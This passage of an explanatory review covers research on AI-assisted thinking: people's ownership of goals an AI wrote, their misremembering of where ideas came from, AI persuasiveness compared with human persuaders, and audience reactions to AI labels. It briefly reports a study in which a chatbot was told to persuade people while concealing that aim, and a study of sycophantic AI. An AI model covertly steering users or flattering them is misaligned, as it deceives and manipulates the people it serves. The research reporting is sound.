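The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little general confidence in their abilities. Chi and colleagues estimate that the loss was about 55 per cent larger for people whose confidence was one standard deviation below average than for people one standard deviation above. They suggest that people with low confidence are also the most likely to ask an AI for help.

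The experiment randomly assigned people to write their own goals or receive the AI's, so it is good evidence that receiving the AI's goals made people less likely to report acting on their goals. It is weaker evidence that the loss of ownership was the reason. A statistical analysis attributed 32 per cent of the effect on reported action to ownership, but the confidence interval for this indirect effect barely excluded zero.

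Chi and colleagues argue that the direction of causation is clear because they measured ownership before people could act. The timing does rule out that acting on a goal created the feeling of ownership. But how much people wanted the goals could have affected both. The model had only a short reflection to work from, and may have chosen goals that people did not much want. People would then have felt less ownership and done less, even if authorship itself made no difference. The lower ratings for "what I truly want" fit this explanation as well as they fit a loss of ownership.

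Participants also reported their own actions, and the goals the AI wrote were more specific. Someone whose goal is to get fitter can count a walk as a concrete action, but someone whose goal is to swim 20 lengths every Tuesday may not. Researchers could separate authorship from content by having everyone choose their own goals and letting the AI write the final wording for half the participants. If those participants still felt less ownership and did less, a poor choice of goals could not explain it.

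### Misremembering whose idea it was

In all these experiments, people were asked about work whose origin was still fresh in their minds or, in Chi and colleagues' second survey, work they had just been asked to recall. In ordinary life, people may forget which ideas came from a chatbot. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 184 people.

Participants first came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and noted each idea in one to three keywords. They had a chatbot for half of the problems. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again with the chatbot available half the time. About six days later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence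 alone or with AI, and how sure they were. Few had guessed that the second session would test their memory.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source | Confidence about the idea's source, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

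People were worst at identifying where an idea came from when they had the chatbot's help with the idea but wrote the sentence themselves. They said the idea was their own in 62 per cent of these cases, a higher error rate than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also made the opposite mistake, crediting the AI with 36 per cent of the ideas they had thought of alone but written up with its help.

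Both mistakes could arise if people judge where an idea came from by who seems to have written the sentence. The test encouraged this because it showed participants the sentences without the original keywords, and 58 per cent said features such as tone or grammar sometimes helped them decide. But people outside an experiment are in much the same position. The woman is likely to remember "magnesium helps you sleep" in her own words, with nothing to remind her that the idea came from a chatbot.

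The 62 per cent figure is probably too high because "with AI" meant only that the chatbot was available. If a participant ignored it, thought of an idea herself and correctly called the idea her own, the experiment counted her answer as wrong. The 36 per cent figure is more reliable because the chatbot was locked while people came up with those ideas. It shows that people do confuse the two sources, but it covers only people who credited the chatbot with their own ideas, not people who claimed the chatbot's ideas as theirs.

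Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing. When people recognised an item, they remembered the source of the idea about 39 per cent of the time and the source of the sentence about 62 per cent of the time. Otherwise they guessed, naming themselves as the source of the idea 57 per cent of the time and the AI as the source of the sentence 60 per cent of the time.

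People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had made these mistakes. When they had written a sentence alone about an idea developed with AI, their average confidence was 80 out of 100, and if anything it was slightly higher when they were wrong. A person who fails to credit an AI may therefore be sincere. Draxler and colleagues' participants did not mention the AI even though they knew what it had done, but after a week some people would claim the same work because they had forgotten the AI's part in it.

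### Holding a conclusion too weakly or too firmly

These findings suggest that people may hold a sound conclusion too weakly because they do not feel they earned it, or an unsound one too firmly because they have forgotten it came from an AI.

Chi and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence for the first risk, since people did less to pursue goals that were better formed. But commitment differs from belief, because someone can be certain that she ought to exercise and still stay at home. In experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues, having a chatbot made people more confident. Neither team measured ownership, but copying an answer involves little of the control or effort that usually creates it. If people did feel little ownership, that did not stop them from being confident. The first risk may therefore concern what people do about a conclusion more than how sure they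 are of it.

People who have not examined the reasons for a conclusion have good grounds to hold it tentatively. But how much the conclusion feels like their own is a poor guide to whether they have examined those reasons, because a familiar writing style or a tedious slider may also increase that feeling.

For the second risk to materialise, a person must forget that an idea came from the AI, and then believe it more because she thinks it is hers. Zindulka and colleagues provide evidence for the forgetting, and Gregg and colleagues for the extra belief. A rough calculation suggests how large the combined effect might be. Suppose people mistake 62 per cent of the AI's ideas for their own, and each mistake raises belief by as much as the label did in the SPOT experiments. The average increase would then be between

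0.62 × 0.23 ≈ 0.14 and 0.62 × 0.34 ≈ 0.21

standard deviations. That is at most about the size of the shift in opinion that Jakesch and colleagues found when people wrote with a biased assistant, and it would be smaller if the 62 per cent is too high.

Forgetting the source could do more harm by making errors harder to correct. Suppose the woman reads that her chatbot often gives bad advice about supplements. She can reconsider taking magnesium if she remembers that the chatbot suggested it, but if she thinks she worked it out herself, she won't see the news as relevant. This could happen even if her belief in magnesium were no stronger than before.

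The same conclusion might carry the first risk at the start and the second later. Chi and colleagues' participants copied the AI's goals word for word and did not come to feel that the goals were their own. Zindulka and colleagues' participants put ideas into their own sentences and often forgot where the ideas had come from. Restating a conclusion may lead people to treat it as their own, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show this.

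No experiment appears to have varied people's sense of ownership of an AI-assisted conclusion and then measured how strongly they believed it. The link between ownership and belief is therefore an inference from research done without AI. Gregg and colleagues' method could test the link directly. Everyone would have the same conversation with a chatbot and receive the same conclusion, which researchers would then call "your theory" for half of them and "the AI's theory" for the rest. Researchers could present evidence against the conclusion and see which group changed its mind more. They could then measure belief again a few weeks later, when some of the second group may have come to think the theory was theirs.

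## How relying on AI affects a person's power to persuade others

Suppose the woman's friend doubts that magnesium would help him, and she wants to convince him. She could paste the chatbot's explanation into a message, explain from memory what she learned from it, or keep the chatbot open while they talk and ask it how to answer his objections. The AI might make her more persuasive in one of these cases and less persuasive in another.

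A person's ability to persuade others about magnesium may depend less on how firmly she believes in it than on what she can say about it. In Jones and colleagues' study, for example, human advisers were no more persuasive overall when they argued for their own first answer.

### Passing on the AI's own arguments

If someone sends a friend text pasted from a chatbot, the friend reads the AI's arguments, so experiments that compare AI and human persuaders give a rough idea of how persuasive the text would be.

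*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no detectable difference between AI and human persuaders. On average, AI persuaders did 0.02 standard deviations better, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

However, the individual results varied far more than chance would explain. Some studies tested single messages from GPT-3, while others tested conversations with newer models. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the model, the topic and the format together, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was about half a standard deviation higher in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated six coefficients from only 12 results, and warn that their analysis may fit the data too closely. It also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than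 GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), gave its human persuaders a financial incentive to talk quiz takers into a particular answer, and paid the quiz takers for correct answers. Half of the 708 quiz takers in this comparison chatted with a human persuader and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

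| Share of quiz takers who chose the persuader's answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer anyway, so the gap between Claude and the human persuaders is a better measure of persuasiveness than either percentage alone. The gap was larger when they argued for wrong answers. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the humans did not.

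Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against much stronger opponents. In three of their experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

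| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

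These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

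The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. The meta-analysis, which covered studies found up to May 2025, drew more than half of its results from single messages, mostly written by older models. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and told the models to persuade by providing information. A friend who receives one pasted paragraph is more like the participants in the older studies.

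### Whether the user inherits the AI's advantage

None of this research tested people who had help from an AI. Hölbling and colleagues compared only AI-generated and human-generated content. Liu, Salvi and colleagues threatened to exclude participants who used AI tools, and Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting. So whether someone who passes on an AI's text becomes as persuasive as the AI depends on where the AI's advantage comes from.

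In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters came mostly from the volume of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

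The limit also cut the number of factual claims the AI made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more checkable claims shifted opinions more. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the suggestion by Liu, Salvi and colleagues that AI persuades by expressing more conviction, and found that this did not explain the AI's lead. Their AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

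A person who pastes the chatbot's full reply may therefore keep much of its persuasive advantage, while someone who condenses it to two sentences may lose most of it. But Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to take part in the conversation, and a friend who is sent 294 words about magnesium may not read them.

People who pass on an AI's text without checking it can also persuade others of things that are false. In these conversations, false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with their partner's sense that they had lied or made things up. If the listener cannot spot the chatbot's mistakes, only the person passing them on can stop them, and that person may not recognise them either.

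The woman's relationship with her friend could matter more than any of this. The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers caution that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. Her friend trusts her, so he may give the pasted arguments more credit than he would give a stranger's, or he may find it odd that her writing suddenly sounds impersonal.

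Someone using a chatbot to help persuade a friend can also tell it what she knows about him. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), people debated either each other or GPT-4, and in some debates one side had basic demographic facts about the other. Without those facts, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.31). A friend's worries and habits are more useful than his age and education, so a user who describes them to the AI might get better arguments than it would produce for persuading a stranger.

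However, the message she sends may not quite reflect her own view. Writing with AI can distort how readers see the writer's opinions, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). If the chatbot turns "it seemed to help me" into a confident case for magnesium, she may convince her friend of more than she believes.

### Explaining from memory

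A person who explains magnesium in her own words depends on what she remembers and understands. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, two marketing professors, studied how learning from an AI summary affects the advice people then give. Their 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants.

In most of the experiments, participants learned about a topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend. Some learned by using a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and others by following links from a standard Google search. Both groups could use their tool for as long as they liked.

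*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that people who used a chatbot felt they had learned less and put less effort into their advice. Their advice was shorter, more generic and contained fewer facts. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) adds that they spent less time learning and writing, felt less ownership of what they wrote, and produced texts that were more alike.

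Melumad and Yun then showed the advice to other people, who did not know how the writers had learned about the topic. These readers found the chatbot users' advice less informative and less helpful, and were less likely to adopt it. A dislike of AI cannot explain this, because the readers did not know AI was involved.

Three further experiments dealt with other explanations:

- The chatbot may simply have given people fewer or less varied facts. To rule this out, Melumad and Yun had 1,979 people type a single query, and then showed everyone the same prepared information. One group saw it as a set of linked websites and the other as a ChatGPT-style summary.
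- People may treat Google and ChatGPT differently. In another experiment, both groups therefore used Google to learn about a healthier lifestyle, one with ordinary results and the other with Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears on the search page.
- A summary may leave people with nowhere to read further. Melumad and Yun tried a version of GPT that gave live web links with its answers, but participants who already had a summary showed little interest in opening them.

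The group that used a chatbot or summary gained shallower knowledge each time. Melumad argues that following links gives people a deeper and more original understanding because they have to interpret the sources and fit them together themselves, work that the AI has already done in a summary.

The experiments support this explanation but do not prove it. Chatbot users also spent less time learning, and an hour with a chatbot might prepare someone as well as an hour with web links. If so, the problem is that people stop too soon, which is easier to fix. Chatbot users may also have known more than they wrote, since people who feel little investment in their advice may leave things out. A quiz on gardening would have shown how much they knew.

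It is also unclear how much persuasiveness people lost, because neither Melumad's article nor Hedrih's gives the size of the differences. With samples this large, even a small difference can be statistically reliable. Participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so they may have taken less care than they would for a real friend, though Hedrih notes that later experiments found the same pattern with topics that mattered to participants personally. Readers' preference for the web users' advice does not mean that it was more correct.

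Even so, the results fit well with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about factual claims. An AI persuades by giving people many facts, but its users have fewer facts to pass on than people who read the websites. The AI's persuasiveness therefore does not carry over to someone who has only read its summary.

### When writers cannot quote their own essays

People who write with an AI may remember little of what they wrote. For a 2025 preprint, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Soon after the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from it, compared with 2 of the 18 people in each of the other groups.

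In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticised the preprint's small sample, its analysis of participants' brain activity and inconsistencies in how it reports its results. The difference in quoting is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation, even with 18 people in a group. But it is unsurprising, since people who paste in a sentence never had to compose it. Quoting is also a poor measure of the ability to argue. The woman could defend magnesium well without repeating any sentence from her message, as long as she understood the reasons.

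### Studies in which AI improves learning

Research on education seems to point the other way. *The calculator analogy*, an article about language models in education, describes four large meta-analyses from 2025 in which the use of language models was associated with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 randomised trials (955 participants) of personalised learning aids built on language models. Students who had the aids scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on theoretical knowledge (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94).

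The trials' results varied so much that this average is a weak guide to any particular case. The prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new trial would fall, runs from −0.81 to 1.88, so the next aid could do serious harm or a great deal of good. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* also cites a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement but scored lower on a test than students who used traditional methods.

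If the average gain is real, it could still be compatible with Melumad and Yun's results. A personalised aid can set questions, correct mistakes and keep a student working for weeks, whereas Melumad and Yun's participants could read a summary once and stop. The comparison group also matters, because following web links is a fairly active way to learn. An AI aid could easily be better than rereading lecture notes but worse than a web search.

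The studies also measure different things. A test covers particular facts, which a good summary may contain. Someone giving advice has to decide what is worth saying and find examples without a question to prompt her. A student could therefore do better on a test after using an AI and still give thinner advice. This is only a guess until someone gives the same learners both tasks.

### Practising with an AI first

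People can also practice an argument with an AI before making it alone. Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of their elite debaters for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point in a past conversation. Then they argued the same issues again without help.

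They shifted opinions by only 1.0 point more than before, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved at all. But their messages were 19 per cent longer and contained 54 per cent more checkable claims, though the number of claims rose only from roughly 3.0 to 4.6 per conversation.

A rough calculation shows how much improvement this should have produced. When the researchers limited the AI, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 and its effect fell by 4.2 points. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as their analysis assumes, and does so at the same rate for people, then 54 per cent more claims should add about

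4.2 × ln(1.54) / ln(37/12) ≈ 1.6 points.

That is well within the confidence interval. The coaching may have helped about as much as a few extra claims could, and the experiment was not precise enough to detect an effect of that size. But the number of claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the limited AI while making fewer than half as many claims.

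Beginners may gain more from AI coaching than world-class debaters, who have little left to learn. In *ACE* (2024), 390 people negotiated with a bot over a used car and then over a summer sublease. Some got feedback from an AI coach after the first negotiation, and others got none. *ACE* attributes the differences in how much people learned to the coach, because the groups were equally motivated. But the bot used standard bargaining tactics, and getting a better deal from it is different from changing a person's mind.

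In both experiments, people had to argue or bargain themselves and then review how they had done, which is much more active than reading a summary. The woman might prepare better for talking to her friend by having the chatbot play a sceptic than by asking it again for the case for magnesium.

### Arguing with the AI still open

There is very little evidence about people who consult an AI during an argument. The closest case is *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* (2025), a study of classroom debates between teams of five. The audience voted before and after, but both teams could use ChatGPT 3.5, so the votes cannot show whether it made anyone more persuasive. The researchers relied mainly on observation and interviews, and were more interested in how the students thought and worked together than in persuasion.

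A person who consults a chatbot no longer depends on her memory, but she still has to read its answer, choose what to use and convey it to the other person. Hackenburg and colleagues' measurements give some idea of how long this might take. Elite debaters took 95 seconds to read, think and write 54 words, so at their pace a typical AI reply of 294 words would take almost nine minutes to write out. She can avoid this delay by pasting the reply if they are texting, but not if they are talking in person.

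Even when researchers limited the AI to short replies at a human pace, it was about as persuasive as coached debaters, who shifted opinions by 9.7 points, while ordinary online workers shifted them by 4.7. An ordinary person who relayed the AI's short replies word for word could in principle double her effect, but a champion debater would gain almost nothing.

In practice, she would probably lose some of that gain. The writers in Bhat and colleagues' study spent much of their time judging the AI's suggestions, and doing so in a live conversation would mean long pauses or half-read answers. She might also choose the weaker of two arguments, or repeat a claim she can't explain when her friend asks what it means. If he brings up magnesium again a week later and she doesn't have her phone with her, she will have to rely on memory.

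## How audiences judge conclusions they know came from AI

When the friend asks the woman how she knows that magnesium helps, she may admit that a chatbot told her. He would know where the advice came from, unlike the readers in Melumad and Yun's experiments. This could affect whether he believes that magnesium works, how good he thinks her explanation is, and how much he trusts her. Researchers have tested all three outcomes using AI labels, which tell an audience that AI produced or helped produce what they are reading. Labels generally affect belief the least and trust in the person the most.

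### Whether people still believe the claim

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, before and after reading a short message supporting it. The positions were that geoengineering is too risky to consider, that importing drugs endangers safety, that colleges should pay athletes salaries, and that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, which cited experts and statistics, and the researchers corrected the factual errors in them.

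In a 2025 preprint, Gallegos and colleagues describe a study in which everyone assigned to a topic read the same text. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had generated it, others that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest nothing about the author. The preprint gives the averages for each group.

| | Rise in agreement, points | Accuracy of the message, 0–100 | Likelihood of sharing it, 0–100 |
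|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | 9.4 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human label | 10.7 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| No label | 9.4 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. After adjusting for topic and first ratings, the AI label changed the message's effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The label therefore probably removed no more than about a fifth of the effect. A human expert may still have a small advantage over an AI, since the confidence interval for that comparison runs from 2.9 points in the human's favour to 0.8 in the AI's.

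Gallegos and colleagues report that 92 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it. That figure seems to include people who had not questioned the label until the researchers asked who wrote the message, so some may have paid the label little attention.

The researchers also checked whether the label's effect depended on people's political party, knowledge of the topic, experience with AI, education or age. It depended only on age, and among older participants the message was about 3 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one.

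The design may have helped the AI label in two ways. The label described the AI as an expert, which a legally required label would not do. The researchers also chose topics on which few people have firm views, because a label can weaken a message only if the message would otherwise persuade people.

A plain label made no difference in conversation either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Their opinions moved 12.6 points towards its position without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent banner identifying it as AI. At least 98 per cent of people in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot, so the banner added almost no information. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires companies to make sure users know they are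 talking to an AI. On this evidence, the rule will do little to reduce a chatbot's influence on people who already know what it is.

People can also doubt a labelled text without changing their minds about its subject. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults a mock BBC article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a sentence attributing it to ChatGPT. That half rated it 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much. However, Wang and colleagues measured support only after people had read the article, so the label may have made no difference to support because the article persuaded hardly anyone to begin with.

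### News stories and images

Labels have larger effects on news. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 people, who trusted a news story 7 to 14 percentage points less if it was labeled "AI-generated". Trust fell whether the story was true or false, so the label didn't help readers tell true stories from false ones. In Lin and Zhang's experiment with 433 people, an AI label made correct science posts seem less credible and false ones seem more credible.

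Some readers may overestimate how much AI contributed to work labelled as AI-generated. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that people doubted labelled headlines, even when they were true or written by humans, because they assumed that AI had produced the whole story.

Labels can also reduce belief in false claims. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans real social media posts with misleading AI-made images. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a label calling the image manipulated lowered it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people intended to share the post.

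A good disclosure of AI use might make readers check a story rather than simply distrust it. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found some sign of this among 40 news readers. They checked sources more often after either a one-line or a detailed disclosure, but trusted the news less only after the detailed one. With so few readers, the study could easily have missed a small loss of trust from the one-line disclosure.

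### Ratings of creative work

The evidence that AI labels reduce ratings is strongest for creative writing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments in which 27,491 people rated poems and stories on measures such as creativity and enjoyment. People gave the same text lower ratings if they believed AI had written it. The average drop was 6.2 per cent, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

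Dolan (2026) recounts in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that researchers tried several ways to stop people from rating creative writing lower when they knew it came from AI, but none reliably helped. The researchers varied the style and replaced human characters with aliens, animals and robots. They told some participants to judge logic and coherence instead of artistic merit. Other participants first read about AI's impressive abilities, or learned the AI's name and gender.

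Describing the AI as a tool that a human author had used did not help either. Readers marked these texts down as much as texts they thought AI had written alone. The best explanation Raj and colleagues found was that readers considered the writing less authentic.

An AI label also lowered ratings of more practical writing. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment by Nikolova and colleagues with 1,511 Americans and 2,117 people in the Netherlands. Participants rated three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Half the participants believed a marketing professional had written the slogans, and the other half believed AI marketing software had. Those who believed AI had written the slogans rated them as less creative and less persuasive.

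That group also found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations, and was less willing to help. Everyone could suggest a slogan of their own at the end, and about 26 per cent of all participants did. The share was 3.4 percentage points lower, or about an eighth, among those who thought AI had written the examples. If the same happens outside experiments, a campaign could lose volunteers by saying that AI wrote its material, even if the material works.

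People in the slogan experiment rated how persuasive the slogans were, but nobody measured whether the slogans made them drink more water. A message can persuade people even if they rate it as unpersuasive. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research in which ratings of political messages did not reliably match their effects on opinion. The slogan experiment's finding about persuasiveness therefore doesn't contradict their experiment.

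### Trust in the person who used AI

Readers can also accept a message but still think less of the person who sent it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment by Rae in which an AI label did not change how much people trusted a text's quality, but made its author seem less qualified and less hard-working.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) studied this loss of trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted a company 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 per cent less. Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its work. It fell even among participants who often used AI,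 though *LLM or Human?* reports that the drop was smaller among those who viewed the technology positively.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to lower legitimacy, meaning that using AI makes a person's behaviour seem less proper for the setting. Their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, examined what people object to by asking 130 Americans about a human resources manager who screened job applicants with ChatGPT. Fifty-four had no concerns. The other 76 called the practice unusual or insincere, or said that the manager was avoiding her work.

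Schilke and Reimann then had 94 people imagine working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Participants who saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less than those who saw no mention of AI (2.38 against 2.81, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations). They also saw his behaviour as less typical and him as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann argue that people first notice that using AI is unusual and only then question someone's effort and sincerity. They did not vary these impressions separately, so the order is uncertain. People also especially want personal attention in a dismissal letter, so the loss of trust might be smaller for a stock report.

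### Staying silent and being found out

Some of Wei and colleagues' respondents hid their use of AI out of shame or fear of stigma, and the trust experiments suggest that their fear was realistic. But hiding it is also risky, because trust falls further when someone else reveals the AI use, for example after running the text through an AI detector, according to what Schilke told Ober.

Suppose a person cares only about keeping her audience's trust. If disclosure costs her D, exposure costs her E, and the chance of exposure is q, then disclosing is the better choice when

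q × E > D, or q > D / E

Disclosure lowered trust in the professor by 16 per cent. If exposure lowered it by 24 per cent (an invented figure), she would lose less trust on average by disclosing only if the chance of exposure were more than two in three. A person who expects no one to find out has a selfish reason to keep quiet. Schilke and Reimann warn that a rule requiring disclosure would therefore put those who obey it at a disadvantage unless someone enforces it.

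The calculation assumes that silence does her no harm unless someone exposes her, which is true only if readers do not suspect AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a study of research abstracts in which readers speculated about who had written a text when they weren't told. Disclosure ended the speculation and made the text seem more trustworthy. Abstracts written by a human and edited by an AI got the highest ratings for clarity, unlike the stories written with AI help in Raj and colleagues' experiments. As AI use becomes common, more readers will suspect it even without a disclosure, and saying nothing may become less of an advantage.

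The penalty for disclosure may also shrink as AI use comes to seem normal, as Schilke and Reimann's explanation predicts. Some support comes from an older experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical Airbnb host profiles and attributed them to an AI or to the hosts. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that people trusted the "AI" profiles less only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of both kinds. If every host uses AI, the label doesn't distinguish one host from another.

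Schilke and Reimann studied first impressions of people the participants barely knew, and they leave open whether the results apply to established relationships. The woman's friend has known her for years and has other reasons to trust her. He might not care that she asked a chatbot, or he might feel more let down than a stranger would if he found out that it had written her message.

### When readers would rather hear it from an AI

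People can be more receptive to an opposing argument from an AI than from a person on the other side. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek gave people messages that contradicted their views, such as a case against vaccination for those in favour of it. Everyone read the same message, but some thought a person had written it and others thought an AI had. Walsh (2025) reports in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that those who thought it came from an AI were more receptive in the first two of four experiments, more willing to share the arguments and look for more information in the third, and less hostile towards the other side in the fourth.

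Tormala's explanation is that people assume a human opponent is uninformed, biased and trying to win, but see AI as well informed, neutral and not trying to persuade them. People can be willing to listen without changing their minds, though, and Walsh does not report that the label made them agree more with the message.

An AI may be trying to persuade people even when they believe it isn't. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was instructed to persuade people and to hide that goal. A third group in their experiment saw the AI label together with these instructions, including the position the chatbot would argue for. This group's opinions moved only 6.3 points, about half as far as in the other groups. Its members argued back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative. They also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and supported stronger penalties against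 it. The disclosure combined several pieces of information, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result is more encouraging than earlier ones on warnings. Telling people that a writing assistant was biased did not protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, warnings that an AI tended to flatter slightly lowered trust in it but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew exactly which conclusion the chatbot was steering them toward, which may have made its arguments easier to resist. This kind of disclosure works only if the operator is honest about the chatbot's instructions.

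### Why labels matter in some cases and not others

AI labels seem to matter more when readers have to rely on the source. The messages in Gallegos and colleagues' study gave reasons, statistics and named experts, which readers could weigh without knowing who wrote the messages. Someone who reads only a headline has to trust whoever reported it, and a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera took it. A poem about grief may also lose some of its meaning if no one felt the grief.

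This fits the evidence better than a division between factual and expressive work, because news stories are factual and labels still hurt them. It also fits a finding that the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* attributes to Ji and Zhang. An "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but strong arguments made up for part of the loss. Labels can therefore sometimes weaken an argument, so Gallegos and colleagues' finding may not hold for every subject.

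The woman's message could contain both kinds of material. If she cites trials of magnesium, her friend can look them up, and it matters little that a chatbot found them. If the message says "I fall asleep much faster now", he has only her word for it, and he may wonder whether she or the chatbot came up with the sentence.

The effect of a label also depends on who readers would otherwise assume wrote the message. In Gallegos and colleagues' group without a label, 39 per cent thought a human had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure, so an AI label would not have surprised many of them. Learning that the author was an AI is more likely to disappoint readers who expected a poet or an attentive professor, and may relieve those who expected a political opponent.

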